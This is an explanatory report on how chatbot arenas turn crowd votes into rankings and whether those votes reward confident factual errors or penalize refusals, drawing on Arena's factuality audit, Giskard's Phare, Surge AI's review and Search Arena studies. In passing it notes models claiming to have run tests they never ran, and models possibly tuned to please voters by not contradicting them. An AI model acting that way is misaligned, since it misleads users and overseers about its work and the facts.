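# Whether Crowd Arena Votes Reward Confident Errors and Penalize Refusals

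## How does an arena turn votes into a ranking?

A chatbot arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the one they prefer. The operator uses the votes to rank the models. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It is now a company called Arena, and its leaderboard ranks large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

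The ranking measures preference, but people often read it as a measure of overall quality. The two can differ because a visitor may prefer a fluent answer with a mistake in it, or vote against an answer that amounts to "I don't know". Whether this happens often enough to distort the ranking depends partly on the voting procedure, which is simple and leaves out a good deal.

### One battle

A battle is one comparison of two models' answers to the same prompt, which the visitor writes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founding paper, that they left the prompt box empty to get varied questions that resemble real use. The platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can vote at once or continue the conversation with both until one looks better.

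Voters choose one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) dates the fourth button to 29 April 2023, a few days after the first battles. In the paper's sample of 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, voters chose "both are bad" 17.1% of the time.

The models' names appear only after the vote. A visitor who knew them beforehand might vote on reputation, so Arena's *FAQ* excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from a separate mode where visitors choose two models by name. In the early data, the team also filtered out conversations that contained a model's or company's name.

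Arena's *How It Works* tells voters to read both responses and "decide which answer best fits your needs". It does not ask them to check facts or give a reason. Voters have no grading rubric either, because Chiang and colleagues thought it too hard to hold so many different people to one standard and asked them only to compare the responses. To get fact-checked verdicts to compare with the crowd's, they used graduate students, who spent three to five minutes on each battle with a search engine available. Ordinary voters can check facts too, but their votes don't show whether they did.

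A visitor who rejects an answer because of a false date presses the same button as one who finds it dull. The public log that Chen and colleagues used records the two models, the vote, the language, the length of each answer and whether it was a refusal, but not the reason for the vote. Researchers have to use other evidence to infer why an answer lost.

### From votes to ratings

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. Some models face stronger opponents than others, so a simple count of wins would reward an easy draw. Arena corrects for this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number, its rating, and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two ratings. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, then, leaving ties aside for a moment,

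P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Suppose A is rated 1,500 and B is rated 1,400. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64. A 100-point lead therefore means that A should get 64% of the votes between the two. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fits ratings for its own small arena by Arena's method, gives the same conversion. Other gaps convert as follows.

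| Rating gap | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 50 points to every rating would change none of them. The familiar four-digit scale comes from chess, and LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes the rescaling as purely cosmetic. Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with e in place of 10 and without the 400, which is a change of units.

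In practice the calculation runs the other way, from votes to ratings. A computer searches for the ratings that would make the actual votes most probable. With two models, this can be done by hand. Suppose A and B meet 100 times, and A wins 50 battles, B wins 30 and voters call 20 a tie. A tie counts as half a win for each model, so A scores 60 and B scores 40, and the rating gap that fits is 400 × log10(60/40), or about 70 points. A's win rate, the share of battles it wins outright, is only 50%. The 64% in the earlier example is also a score that counts each tie as half a win, so it could represent 54 wins, 20 ties and 26 losses.

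When an arena has many models, ratings predict the results for pairs that voters have seldom or never compared. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 above C, then A should get 76% of the votes against C. This prediction is accurate only to the extent that a single number can describe a model. A model that wins on programming questions and loses on history questions gets a rating in between, which depends on how many visitors ask about each subject.

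"Both are bad" also counts as half a win for each side in the fit that Huang and colleagues describe, so a battle in which the voter catches both models in a falsehood has the same effect on the ratings as a tie between two excellent answers. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Voters had become harder to please, but the ranking barely changed. Likewise, an error that every model makes equally often will not change any model's rating, however serious it is.

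The site adopted this method in December 2023. Until then LMSYS, the research collective that ran it, used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts a player's rating after each game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. In its December post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS reasoned that most models stay fixed and that it had the complete history of battles, so it could fit all the votes at once and ignore their order. This made the ratings more stable and the margins of error more accurate.

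The same post warns against reading rating gaps too literally. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1,201, and the June version scored 1,152. With a 49-point gap, the March version should win about 57% of the votes between the two. But it had left the site in late June and had never been compared with the models added later, and LMSYS could not rule out that the voters or their questions had changed since then. LMSYS put the March version back online to collect new votes.

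Chance also adds error. A thousand decisive votes between two evenly matched models give the gap between them a margin of error of about 22 points either way, at the usual 95% level. Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also sets a thousand votes as the minimum for listing a model, though most models collect more. Arena now prints a "rank spread" next to each rank, showing the best and worst places that the margins of error allow. The policy also provides for reweighting so that models gain nothing from being shown more often. Since May 2025, the default table has used style control, a statistical adjustment for differences in answer length and formatting.

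### Who votes, and on what

Anyone with a browser can vote, and nobody draws a sample of the public. Sacra's investment research piece *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs* points out that Arena does not pay its voters directly. They get free use of models that may otherwise cost money. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who liked to try the latest models, and listed this as a limitation of the study. Arena now describes a wider community that includes students, developers and everyday users.

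By January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The user count is approximate because it is based on scrambled network addresses in the log. Someone who votes from both home and work may be counted twice, and people who share an office connection may be counted as a single user.

The method's most distinctive feature is that people judge answers to their own questions. They know what they wanted, which a hired grader can only guess. A fresh question also cannot have leaked into a model's training data along with its answer, as the questions on a fixed exam can. The prompts are varied. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest made up only about 1% of the total.

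The drawback comes from the same source, because people tend to ask about things they do not know and so often cannot judge the answers. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks when a medieval king died has little to go on beyond the two answers. The visitor can tell that at least one is wrong if they disagree, but has no reason to doubt them if both give the same false year.

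Many prompts also have no factual answer. Requests for poems and original jokes were among the sixteen largest topics, and a model's knowledge can have little effect on votes there. Chiang and colleagues showed how much the topic matters in a small test that compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. An overall rating averages over such differences, weighted by how often visitors ask about each topic. Chiang and colleagues also conceded that their study assessed helpfulness and overlooked safety.

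### From research project to scorecard

LMSYS began collecting votes in April 2023. On 3 May it published a blog post, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that described the battle procedure and gave a first table of ratings. In September 2024 the project moved to its own website under the name LMArena, which LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented as a way to give it more independence. It became a company in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), and took its present name, Arena, on 28 January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported 10 million monthly visitors and a total of 82 million votes by June. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* covers the latest funding round, in October, and mentions a new alignment category in which Arena scores models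 for faults including false attributions.

Developers have commercial reasons to care about their rank. The Next Web calls the leaderboard the de facto scorecard for frontier models, and Sacra's analysts see a place on it as marketing. Developers are also Arena's customers. In a funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories that use its evaluations to improve their models. The leaderboard policy allows a developer to enter several unreleased variants of a model under code names and see their scores privately, and Arena shares conversation data from those tests to help with further work. The votes can therefore influence which variant a developer releases and how it trains the next one, so a bias in the votes could end up in the models.

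The French state has run a second arena, Compar:IA, since October 2024 through its Ministry of Culture and its digital directorate, DINUM. Much as on Arena, visitors compare two unnamed models and vote before the names appear, although in about a fifth of the decisive votes the visitor had chosen the pair. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, counted roughly 208,000 reactions in the public data, of which they analysed 137,293 decisive votes on conversations in French. They left ties out instead of splitting them, so their ratings are not exactly comparable with Arena's, even though a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds on both scales. Compar:IA describes its ranking as a measure of preference, not accuracy.

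### Errors, refusals and caveats

Studies of arena votes sort answers by what is wrong with them or what they fail to do, and the labels vary between studies. Some invented examples help distinguish the categories.

Suppose a visitor asks when the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened. The correct year is 1890. An answer that gives 1882 contains a *factual error*, a checkable claim that is false. If it states the year without hedging, it is also a *confident error*. The answer "possibly 1882, but I am not certain" contains the same factual error but is not a confident one. A factual error may be a plain mistake, like this one, or an invention, often called a hallucination, such as a line from an opening speech that nobody gave.

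An *abstention* is a statement such as "I don't know the year" given in place of a factual claim. An answer can contain an abstention on one point and still cover the rest of the question, for instance by naming the bridge's designers without giving the date.

A refusal declines the task as a whole. An *ethical refusal* is made on grounds of safety, law or propriety, such as when a visitor asks how to get into a neighbour's locked flat and the model replies that it will not help with a break-in. A *technical refusal* comes from a lack of knowledge, data or ability, such as when a visitor asks for this morning's price of a share and a model without web access replies that it has no live data. Abstentions and refusals overlap in one case, when the visitor asks only for a single fact and the model replies "I don't know", which is both an abstention and a technical refusal.

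A *caveat* is a stated limit or warning in an answer that still attempts the task. For example, an answer might give the usual adult dose of ibuprofen and add that people with kidney disease should speak to a doctor first. Some studies call this a disclaimer. The *refusal penalty* is the drop in win rate associated with refusing, whether or not the refusal itself caused it.

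## Do models that win votes make fewer factual errors?

If voters notice factual errors and dislike them, highly rated models should also be the more accurate ones. Arena tested this in 2026 by comparing models' ratings with their accuracy on a large sample of fact-checked answers from its own battles. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, had made a similar comparison in 2025 using results from its own test. Both concluded that a high rating is a poor guide to accuracy, although Giskard partly reversed that conclusion within eight months.

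### How Arena checked two million claims

Arena published its audit, *Factuality in the Arena*, on 14 July 2026, along with a version of the leaderboard that accounts for accuracy. The audit starts with a random sample of battles. An automated system splits each answer into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be true or false on their own. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains one claim about her birthplace and another about her birth year.

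A filter then keeps only the claims that a web search could settle. In Arena's examples, it keeps claims about the US president's age and the default setting of a function in PyTorch, a programming library. It removes an opinion on whether the president is doing a good job and a detail about Bob, an eight-year-old in a made-up story.

Search agents, AI programs that look things up on the web, estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. Arena calibrates these probabilities using claims whose truth it has already established. The aim is for about eight in ten claims with a probability of 0.8 to be true.

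The last step is to average the probabilities for each answer and compare the two averages. Suppose one answer makes four claims, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, and the other makes two, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.93. The averages are 0.76 and 0.95, so the second answer wins the battle on factuality, regardless of how the visitor voted. A separate rule covers battles in which only one answer makes a checkable claim.

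Arena checked more than 2 million claims this way. About 1.3 million came from around 130,000 battles in Text Arena, the main ranking for written answers. Over 700,000 came from around 40,000 battles in Search Arena, where models can use the web. At least one of the two answers contained a checkable claim in 76% of the Text Arena battles and 88% of the Search Arena battles. Answers averaged five claims in Text Arena and nearly ten in Search Arena.

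In Text Arena, 87% of claims were found true, compared with 89% in Search Arena. Text Arena answers averaged five claims, which means about two false claims in every three answers. Search Arena answers averaged roughly one false claim each. These averages include answers that make no claims, so answers that do state facts contain more errors on average. The small gap between 87% and 89% does not measure the benefit of web access, because the two sets of models were answering different questions. Arena automatically sends prompts that probably need the web to Search Arena.

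Accuracy varied a little by subject. Models did best on mathematics, reasonably well on software, medicine and science, and worst on law and government.

### What the audit found about models

Arena found a "weak positive correlation" between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. It calls the two signals largely orthogonal, meaning that one is a poor predictor of the other. Its write-up gives no figure for the correlation.

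Arena also looked at how the ranking changes when accuracy counts, by fitting a single set of ratings to the votes and the factuality results together. The weight on factuality ranges from 0% (votes only) to 100% (factuality only). Most of the models at the top of the vote ranking lose score as the weight on factuality increases. The pattern differs between developers, as this summary of Arena's results shows.

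| Developer | Score as factuality gains weight | Factuality of successive models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rises or stays flat | Steady improvement |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Rises or stays flat | Fell sharply with Grok 4.1, then recovered |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Falls or stays flat | Roughly level over the past year |
| Google (Gemini) | Falls or stays flat | Roughly level over the past year, with the older Gemini 2.5 models still the most factual |
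| Meta (Muse Spark) | Falls heavily | Large improvement in version 1.1, but still behind other leading developers |

Baidu's Ernie 5.1 also fell heavily, and most open-weight models fell to a lesser degree. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was Anthropic's most factual Opus model until version 4.8 surpassed it. Grok 4.3 was more factual than the 4.1 series, but voters liked it far less than neighbouring models. Over the same period, preference scores rose for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's factuality also rose steadily.

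These results are for the models available in July 2026, and several developers have since released new ones. The method seems unchanged, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no revision to it up to 26 October 2026.

### What a weak correlation shows

Most of the audit's winners lose ground once accuracy counts, but that would happen even if voters did not favor errors, so it is not proof that they do. If the correlation between preference and factuality were, hypothetically, 0.2, a model two standard deviations above average in preference would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in factuality. It would still be more accurate than most models, but its score would fall as weight shifted from preference to factuality. The same thing happens whenever someone picks the top scorers on one test and re-ranks them on a loosely related test.

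The correlation between models' accuracy and their ratings is slightly positive. If voters favoured errors strongly enough to decide the ranking, it would be negative, because more accurate models would tend to have lower ratings. Voters could still care only about the writing, or mildly favour confident mistakes. A better model may both know more and write better, so its rating could rise with its accuracy in either case.

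A weak correlation also has more ordinary causes. In about a quarter of Text Arena battles, neither answer contains a checkable claim, yet those votes count in full towards the preference score. The difference in accuracy between two good models may also be too small for a voter to act on. If two models each make five claims per answer, and one gets 86% of them right and the other 90%, the first makes one extra error in every five answers. A voter who caught every mistake would still have to decide most battles between them on something else. Random error in the factuality scores weakens the correlation further. Arena notes that its margins of error tend to widen as factuality gets more weight, because it has fact-checked only some of the battles people voted on.

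Arena could test this more directly by reporting how often people chose the more accurate answer in the audited battles. It has truth scores for both answers in each battle and should also have the visitor's vote, but its published comparison covers only whole models. Arena suggests that refusing to give information makes an answer perfectly factual but unpopular, and that a long answer full of facts can look comprehensive and win the vote despite containing errors. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the audit's published results do not measure either.

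### Shares of true claims and numbers of errors

The audit scores each model by the share of its claims that are correct, so it does not directly measure which models make fewer errors. Suppose two models each get 90% of their claims right, but one makes five claims per answer and the other makes twenty. The first will average one error every two answers, and the second will average two errors per answer. If voters like the longer answers, the second model will rise in the vote ranking while exposing people to four times as many errors, and the correlation between preference and factuality will not reflect the difference.

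Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) concedes part of this. It compares a helpful, detailed answer that is 90% true with a very short one that is entirely true, and argues that people would want the short one only when the stakes are extremely high. The detailed answer might get 18 of 20 claims right and the short one 2 of 2, so the short answer would score higher on factuality with a ninth as many correct claims. Averaging can also favor the longer answer. One with 16 true claims and four false ones scores 80%, while one with a single true claim and a single false one scores 50%, even though the longer answer contains four times as many errors. The average also gives a wrong birth year the same weight as a wrong drug dose.

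Answer length does not have a simple effect on errors in practice. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Models that reasoned for longer before answering wrote longer answers with more claims, which left more room for error. But larger models, which tend to do better on arenas, hallucinated less. The rate fell from 79.5% for Claude Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. These rates are much higher than the 13% of false claims in Arena's audit, presumably because the researchers chose difficult questions in error-prone areas and also checked whether each cited source existed and supported the claim.

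### How far to trust the checkers

The fact-checkers in the audit are themselves AI systems, and their mistakes could distort the results. Because false claims are a small minority, even a low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of the claims marked false. If the checkers caught every false claim but wrongly rejected one true claim in twenty, a measured accuracy of 87% would mean that nearly 92% of the claims were true, and over a third of the supposed errors would be correct statements. Calibration should remove this kind of bias on average, but it may not for a particular model or subject whose claims are unlike those in the calibration set, such as a model that adds obscure facts that few web pages mention.

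Arena calls the checking "very pedantic". It counts a claim as factual if credible internet sources support it. That rule is sensible unless the sources disagree or are out of date. Arena's example of incorrect information is that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall. This has been the tower's official height since engineers added an antenna in 2022, but older pages still list 324 metres.

Some errors also fall outside the audit. If a model claims to have run tests that it never ran, a web search cannot expose the false claim. Arena classes such claims as hallucinations and leaves them out of its factuality score.

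Bias towards particular developers is harder to rule out. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. That finding is about choosing between whole answers, and checking a date against a web page leaves less room for favouritism. But Arena's write-up does not name the models that do the checking or give their error rate, which makes it harder to accept the result that OpenAI's newest models are generally the most factual.

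Arena was also auditing its own product. Two weeks earlier it had announced annualised revenue of $100 million, and its customers include developers whose models it ranks. Its finding that votes don't measure everything that matters counts in its favour, because a company in that position might be expected to find the opposite. But the finding was also the reason for the new leaderboard that Arena launched the same day.

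An outside test ranks developers in a different order, mostly because it measures something different. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of hard factual questions from several professional fields. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly in spring 2026, the most of any model. But its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, was 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly, and declined or only partly answered about 6%.

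So the same company's models can look the most factual in one test and the most likely to make things up in another. This is probably because arena visitors mostly ask about things models know, where a habit of guessing does little harm, while Artificial Analysis deliberately asks about things models often don't know. The rankings also change quickly. In a later table from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, with 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score.

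*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found evidence of a much closer link between ratings and knowledge. It compared the arena ratings of 13 models with their results on many standard tests. Ratings correlated most strongly, at about 0.97, with scores on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The correlation was weak for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Picking the highest of many correlations among 13 models inflates the figure, but 0.97 is too high to dismiss as luck.

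The two findings can both be right. In a group that ranges from weak to strong models, knowledge and popularity are likely to rise together, since weak models are bad at nearly everything. The leading models differ less in knowledge, so other qualities can decide the vote. GPT-5.5, for example, took the lead in Artificial Analysis's index of objective tests when it came out. But *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, noted that the model missed the top five in most of Arena's rankings, where Claude Opus models held the first places.

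### Giskard's comparison

Giskard's test, Phare, predates Arena's audit and takes the opposite approach. Giskard writes its own questions, scores models on them, and then compares the scores with arena ratings. The hallucination tests described in *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) are in English, French and Spanish and have four parts. The first has 679 simple factual questions drawn from Wikipedia and news reports. The second has 876 questions based on satirical articles, such as those in *The Onion*, and each question assumes something that never happened. The third tests whether a model rejects 580 conspiracy theories, urban legends and other false claims. The fourth has 698 items that test whether a model fills in the settings of software tools correctly when a user's request is incomplete or uses the wrong units.

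The first edition tested 17 models, none of which were reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged the answers to most of the questions, deciding by majority vote whether each was acceptable. People reviewed samples of the verdicts, and in one check of 100 answers to the satire-based questions they found six wrong verdicts.

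*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), the post announcing the results, reports a "concerning disconnect" between user preference and resistance to hallucination. Its main example is a question, taken from satire, about which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. One model answered that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement between President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni, but no such agreement exists. Dora thinks such an eloquent answer would probably do well with users, which may be true, but Giskard did not have users vote on it.

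The statistical evidence is weaker than the announcement suggests. Le Jeune and colleagues compared each model's arena rating with its score on each part of the test, and found weak negative correlations for the satire-based questions, the false claims and the tool tasks. With only 17 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.48 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so weak ones are hard to distinguish from zero. They did not report a negative correlation for plain factual questions, which are the closest match to what Arena measured. There is also no particular reason to expect a chat ranking to predict how well a model fills in the settings of a booking tool. Dora also suggests that tuning a model to please users can make it less accurate, but correlations across 17 models cannot establish that causal claim.

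Phare also has a result on length that points in the opposite direction from HalluHard's. When Giskard instructed models to be brief, 11 of the 17 became significantly worse at handling the satire-based questions, with drops of up to 20%. Longer answers offer more opportunities for error, but Dora's explanation for the drops is that a model needs space to point out a false assumption and correct it.

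### The second edition

Giskard repeated the exercise on newer models, including reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got a different result. Higher-rated models tended to be more factual, and *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) calls the arena rating "a strong predictor of hallucination robustness." The post reports almost no link between the rating and resistance to misinformation, which the satire-based questions test. However, its summary of key findings is not entirely consistent with this, because it lists misinformation among the areas where more capable models are safer.

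The strong link is harder to interpret because the post also reports that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor of 18 months earlier, even though newer flagships usually have higher arena ratings. If both results hold, the link must come mainly from differences between developers, or between large and small models, and not from progress over time. That would fit Arena's finding that preference scores have risen while factuality has not changed at several companies.

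The second edition appeared on 16 December 2025, so its newest models are now about a year old. On plain facts, its finding is closer to the opposite of the 2025 headline. Like the first edition, it finds no link between a model's rating and how it handles false premises. Berenstein suspects that voters reward models that do not contradict them. Voters may equally have failed to notice that the premise was false, since they wrote the question themselves. False premises may also be too rare on arenas to affect ratings, since a request for a poem or a bug fix gives the model none to correct.

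## Do voters notice errors in the answers they compare?

A voter shown a false statement may miss it, reject it, or notice it and still prefer the answer containing it for other reasons. A weak link between ratings and accuracy is not enough to tell these cases apart. That requires checking the answers in individual battles and comparing the results with the votes. Arena acknowledges that votes may not always reflect factuality because checking claims by hand is slow. The studies that have made this comparison are small, and their main figures are hard to reconcile. One company disagreed with more than half of the votes it reviewed, while fact-checkers at Berkeley agreed with about three-quarters.

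### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

The harshest figure comes from Surge AI, which sells expert-reviewed training data. It reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge blames visitors who skim the answers for two seconds and pick the longer, more heavily formatted or more confident one.

It gives two examples. In a battle about *The Wizard of Oz*, the winning answer claimed Dorothy speaks a certain line when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed the line at her arrival in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer explained that they hold different amounts.

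The cake-pan error is easy to work out. The round pan has a radius of 4.5 inches, so its area is π × 4.5², or about 64 square inches. The rectangular pan's area is 9 × 13, or 117 square inches. If both are equally deep, the rectangular pan holds about 1.8 times as much batter, so a baker who trusted the winning answer could have batter overflow into the oven. The voter could have seen that the rectangular pan is larger without using π, because a 9-inch circle fits inside a 9-inch square, and the rectangular pan is that square with four more inches on one side.

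So at least one voter chose an answer with an error the voter could have caught with a moment's thought. Surge says the voter chose it because it looked more confident. That may be right, but the vote doesn't include a reason, and testing the explanation would require an experiment that changes only the answer's tone.

The 52% figure is much weaker evidence than the examples. Surge does not explain how it picked the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew how the visitor had voted, or how it counted ties. Ties alone could change the result a good deal, because a visitor's vote for model A may or may not count as a disagreement when the reviewer calls the battle a tie. A reviewer who tossed a coin would disagree with 50% of the votes that have a clear winner, so 52%, taken literally, means that the crowd does slightly worse than chance. No other study has found a result close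 to that. Surge also gives no measurement to support its two-second figure.

The examples are hand-picked, as Surge implies by calling them emblematic. Even if reviewers agreed with three-quarters of the votes, a set of 500 would contain about 125 disagreements to choose from. Surge also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, as a commenter noted in jumploops's forum thread *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. The company sells the expert judgement that it says the arena lacks. Another commenter said he tests models on niche subjects he knows well so that he can easily spot mistakes. Someone replied that he was probably not a typical voter.

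### How often experts agree with the crowd

Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS documented their own check much better. They took 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were graduate students who fact-checked the answers without knowing which model had written which.

Each cell below shows how often two judges agreed, followed in brackets by how often they would have agreed by chance.

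| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | Crowd and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 73% (75%) | 78% (73%) | 90% (79%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% (67%) | 83% (71%) | 79% (76%) |

The chance figures are high because GPT-4-Turbo was by far the strongest model and everybody chose it most of the time. Against Llama-2-13B, the crowd gave it 81.2% of the wins and the first expert gave it 89.4%. Even if their choices were unrelated, both would pick GPT-4-Turbo in 0.812 × 0.894 of the battles and Llama in 0.188 × 0.106, so they would agree 75% of the time. This calculation ignores ties, and with so few battles a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

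LMSYS concluded from agreement rates of 72% to 83% that the votes were of decent quality. That conclusion looks generous for single votes, given how often raters would agree by chance. The crowd agreed with one expert clearly more often than chance in the GPT-3.5 battles, and with the other expert no more often than chance in the Llama battles. But the two experts agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance in the GPT-3.5 battles, so some of the disagreement must come from questions with no single right answer.

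According to LMSYS, crowd voters agree with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agree with each other, mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The gap averages about 14 points in the Llama battles but only 1 point in the GPT-3.5 battles, perhaps because Llama-2-13B, a small model, made more errors for the experts to find.

The experts also favoured GPT-4-Turbo more strongly than the crowd did. They gave it 87% to 89% of the wins against Llama-2-13B, compared with the crowd's 81%. On Arena's scale, the experts' win rates correspond to a lead of 330 to 370 points, and the crowd's to a lead of about 250. The pattern was similar against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Whatever the voters missed therefore made the weaker models look closer to GPT-4-Turbo than they were, but did not put them ahead. This would happen if voters overlooked errors at random, or if they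 mildly preferred confident errors.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller check on votes from the arena of the same name. Three experts judged 100 battles and, with ties left out, agreed with the visitor 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That rate would result if the visitor and the expert shared a good reason for the same verdict in 36% of battles and chose at random in the rest. The check shows, as intended, that people do not vote at random. It is weaker evidence about errors, because an expert who disagrees may have misjudged what the visitor needed.

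Careful people can also disagree. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, recruited four computer science undergraduates to rate answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time, could ask for clarification and rated five separate qualities, including reasoning and writing style. Their agreement was still poor, ranging from −0.12 to 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So if a reviewer disagrees with half the votes on questions like these, that does not show the voters were wrong.

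### Citations that do not support the claim

In Search Arena, answers link to their sources, so voters can check a claim by clicking. Miroyan and colleagues tested whether the votes suggest that people do this. They collected about 12,000 votes on answers from 13 models over seven weeks in spring 2025 and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

For about 800 of the conversations, they went further and checked the citations. An automated pipeline split each answer into claims, paired each claim with the link next to it and fetched the linked page. A language model then judged whether the page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. The researchers counted each kind of citation in both answers and added the differences to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, the model becomes

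log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + 0.29 × S + 0.27 × I + c × C

S, I and C are A's leads over B in supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations, on a normalised scale. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit lead in either supporting or irrelevant citations gives A a 57% chance of winning. The coefficient for contradicting citations, c, was not significantly different from zero.

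If many voters opened the links and cared about what they found, irrelevant citations should help an answer much less than supporting ones, and contradicting citations should hurt it. Neither pattern appears. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway people.

This result should be interpreted cautiously. A claim can be true even if the cited page is about something else, so an irrelevant citation is not necessarily a factual error. Among such cases, the researchers found invented connections and claims that subtly departed from the source, but also pages that were merely tangential to the topic. Contradicting citations are presumably rarer, so 800 conversations may be too few to detect a penalty for them.

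Miroyan and colleagues also stress that the analysis is correlational. Nobody tested whether swapping a good link for a bad one in the same answer changed the votes. An answer with many citations of any kind probably also makes more claims and covers more of the question, and voters may like it for that. Models that retrieve more web pages cite more sources, and for one of Perplexity's models, the version that retrieved more had a higher win rate (63.9% against 57.6%). The extra citations could be a by-product of more thorough research. The coefficients would be much the same if voters ignored the links and rewarded the coverage.

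One result suggests that some voters react to the substance of an answer. Answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often, which is odd if people reward citations for looking authoritative. When the researchers read some of the losing answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. In one comparison about sports news, for instance, the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information.

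The influence of citations on votes may also depend on who is voting. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar platform for questions about the scientific literature, where the number of citations influenced votes much less than in Search Arena. People who work with references may be less swayed by them, although the two platforms also differ in their questions and models.

### Do voters prefer the model that can look things up?

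A second experiment in Search Arena reflects better on voters. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental in the ordinary Text Arena both with and without web search, and hid the citations so that voters could not tell which version had used the web. Overall, the two versions did about equally well. In 544 battles, voters preferred the search version 143 times and the other 156 times, and called 245 a tie.

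On factual lookups, questions that ask for one specific fact, voters preferred answers from a model with search to answers from the same model without it (p = 0.012). The answers had no citations that could have swayed them. This comparison is the closest thing in the Search Arena data to a test of whether voters notice accuracy. A model with search should get more facts right, so the preference is what one would expect if voters can often tell a right answer from a wrong one.

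But nobody checked whether the preferred answers were more accurate. Miroyan and colleagues explain the preference by the precise figures, dates and names that web search brings into an answer, but a voter could like precise figures, even invented ones, without knowing whether they are correct. The researchers also tested several kinds of prompt separately, which makes a p-value of 0.012 weaker evidence than it would be from a single test.

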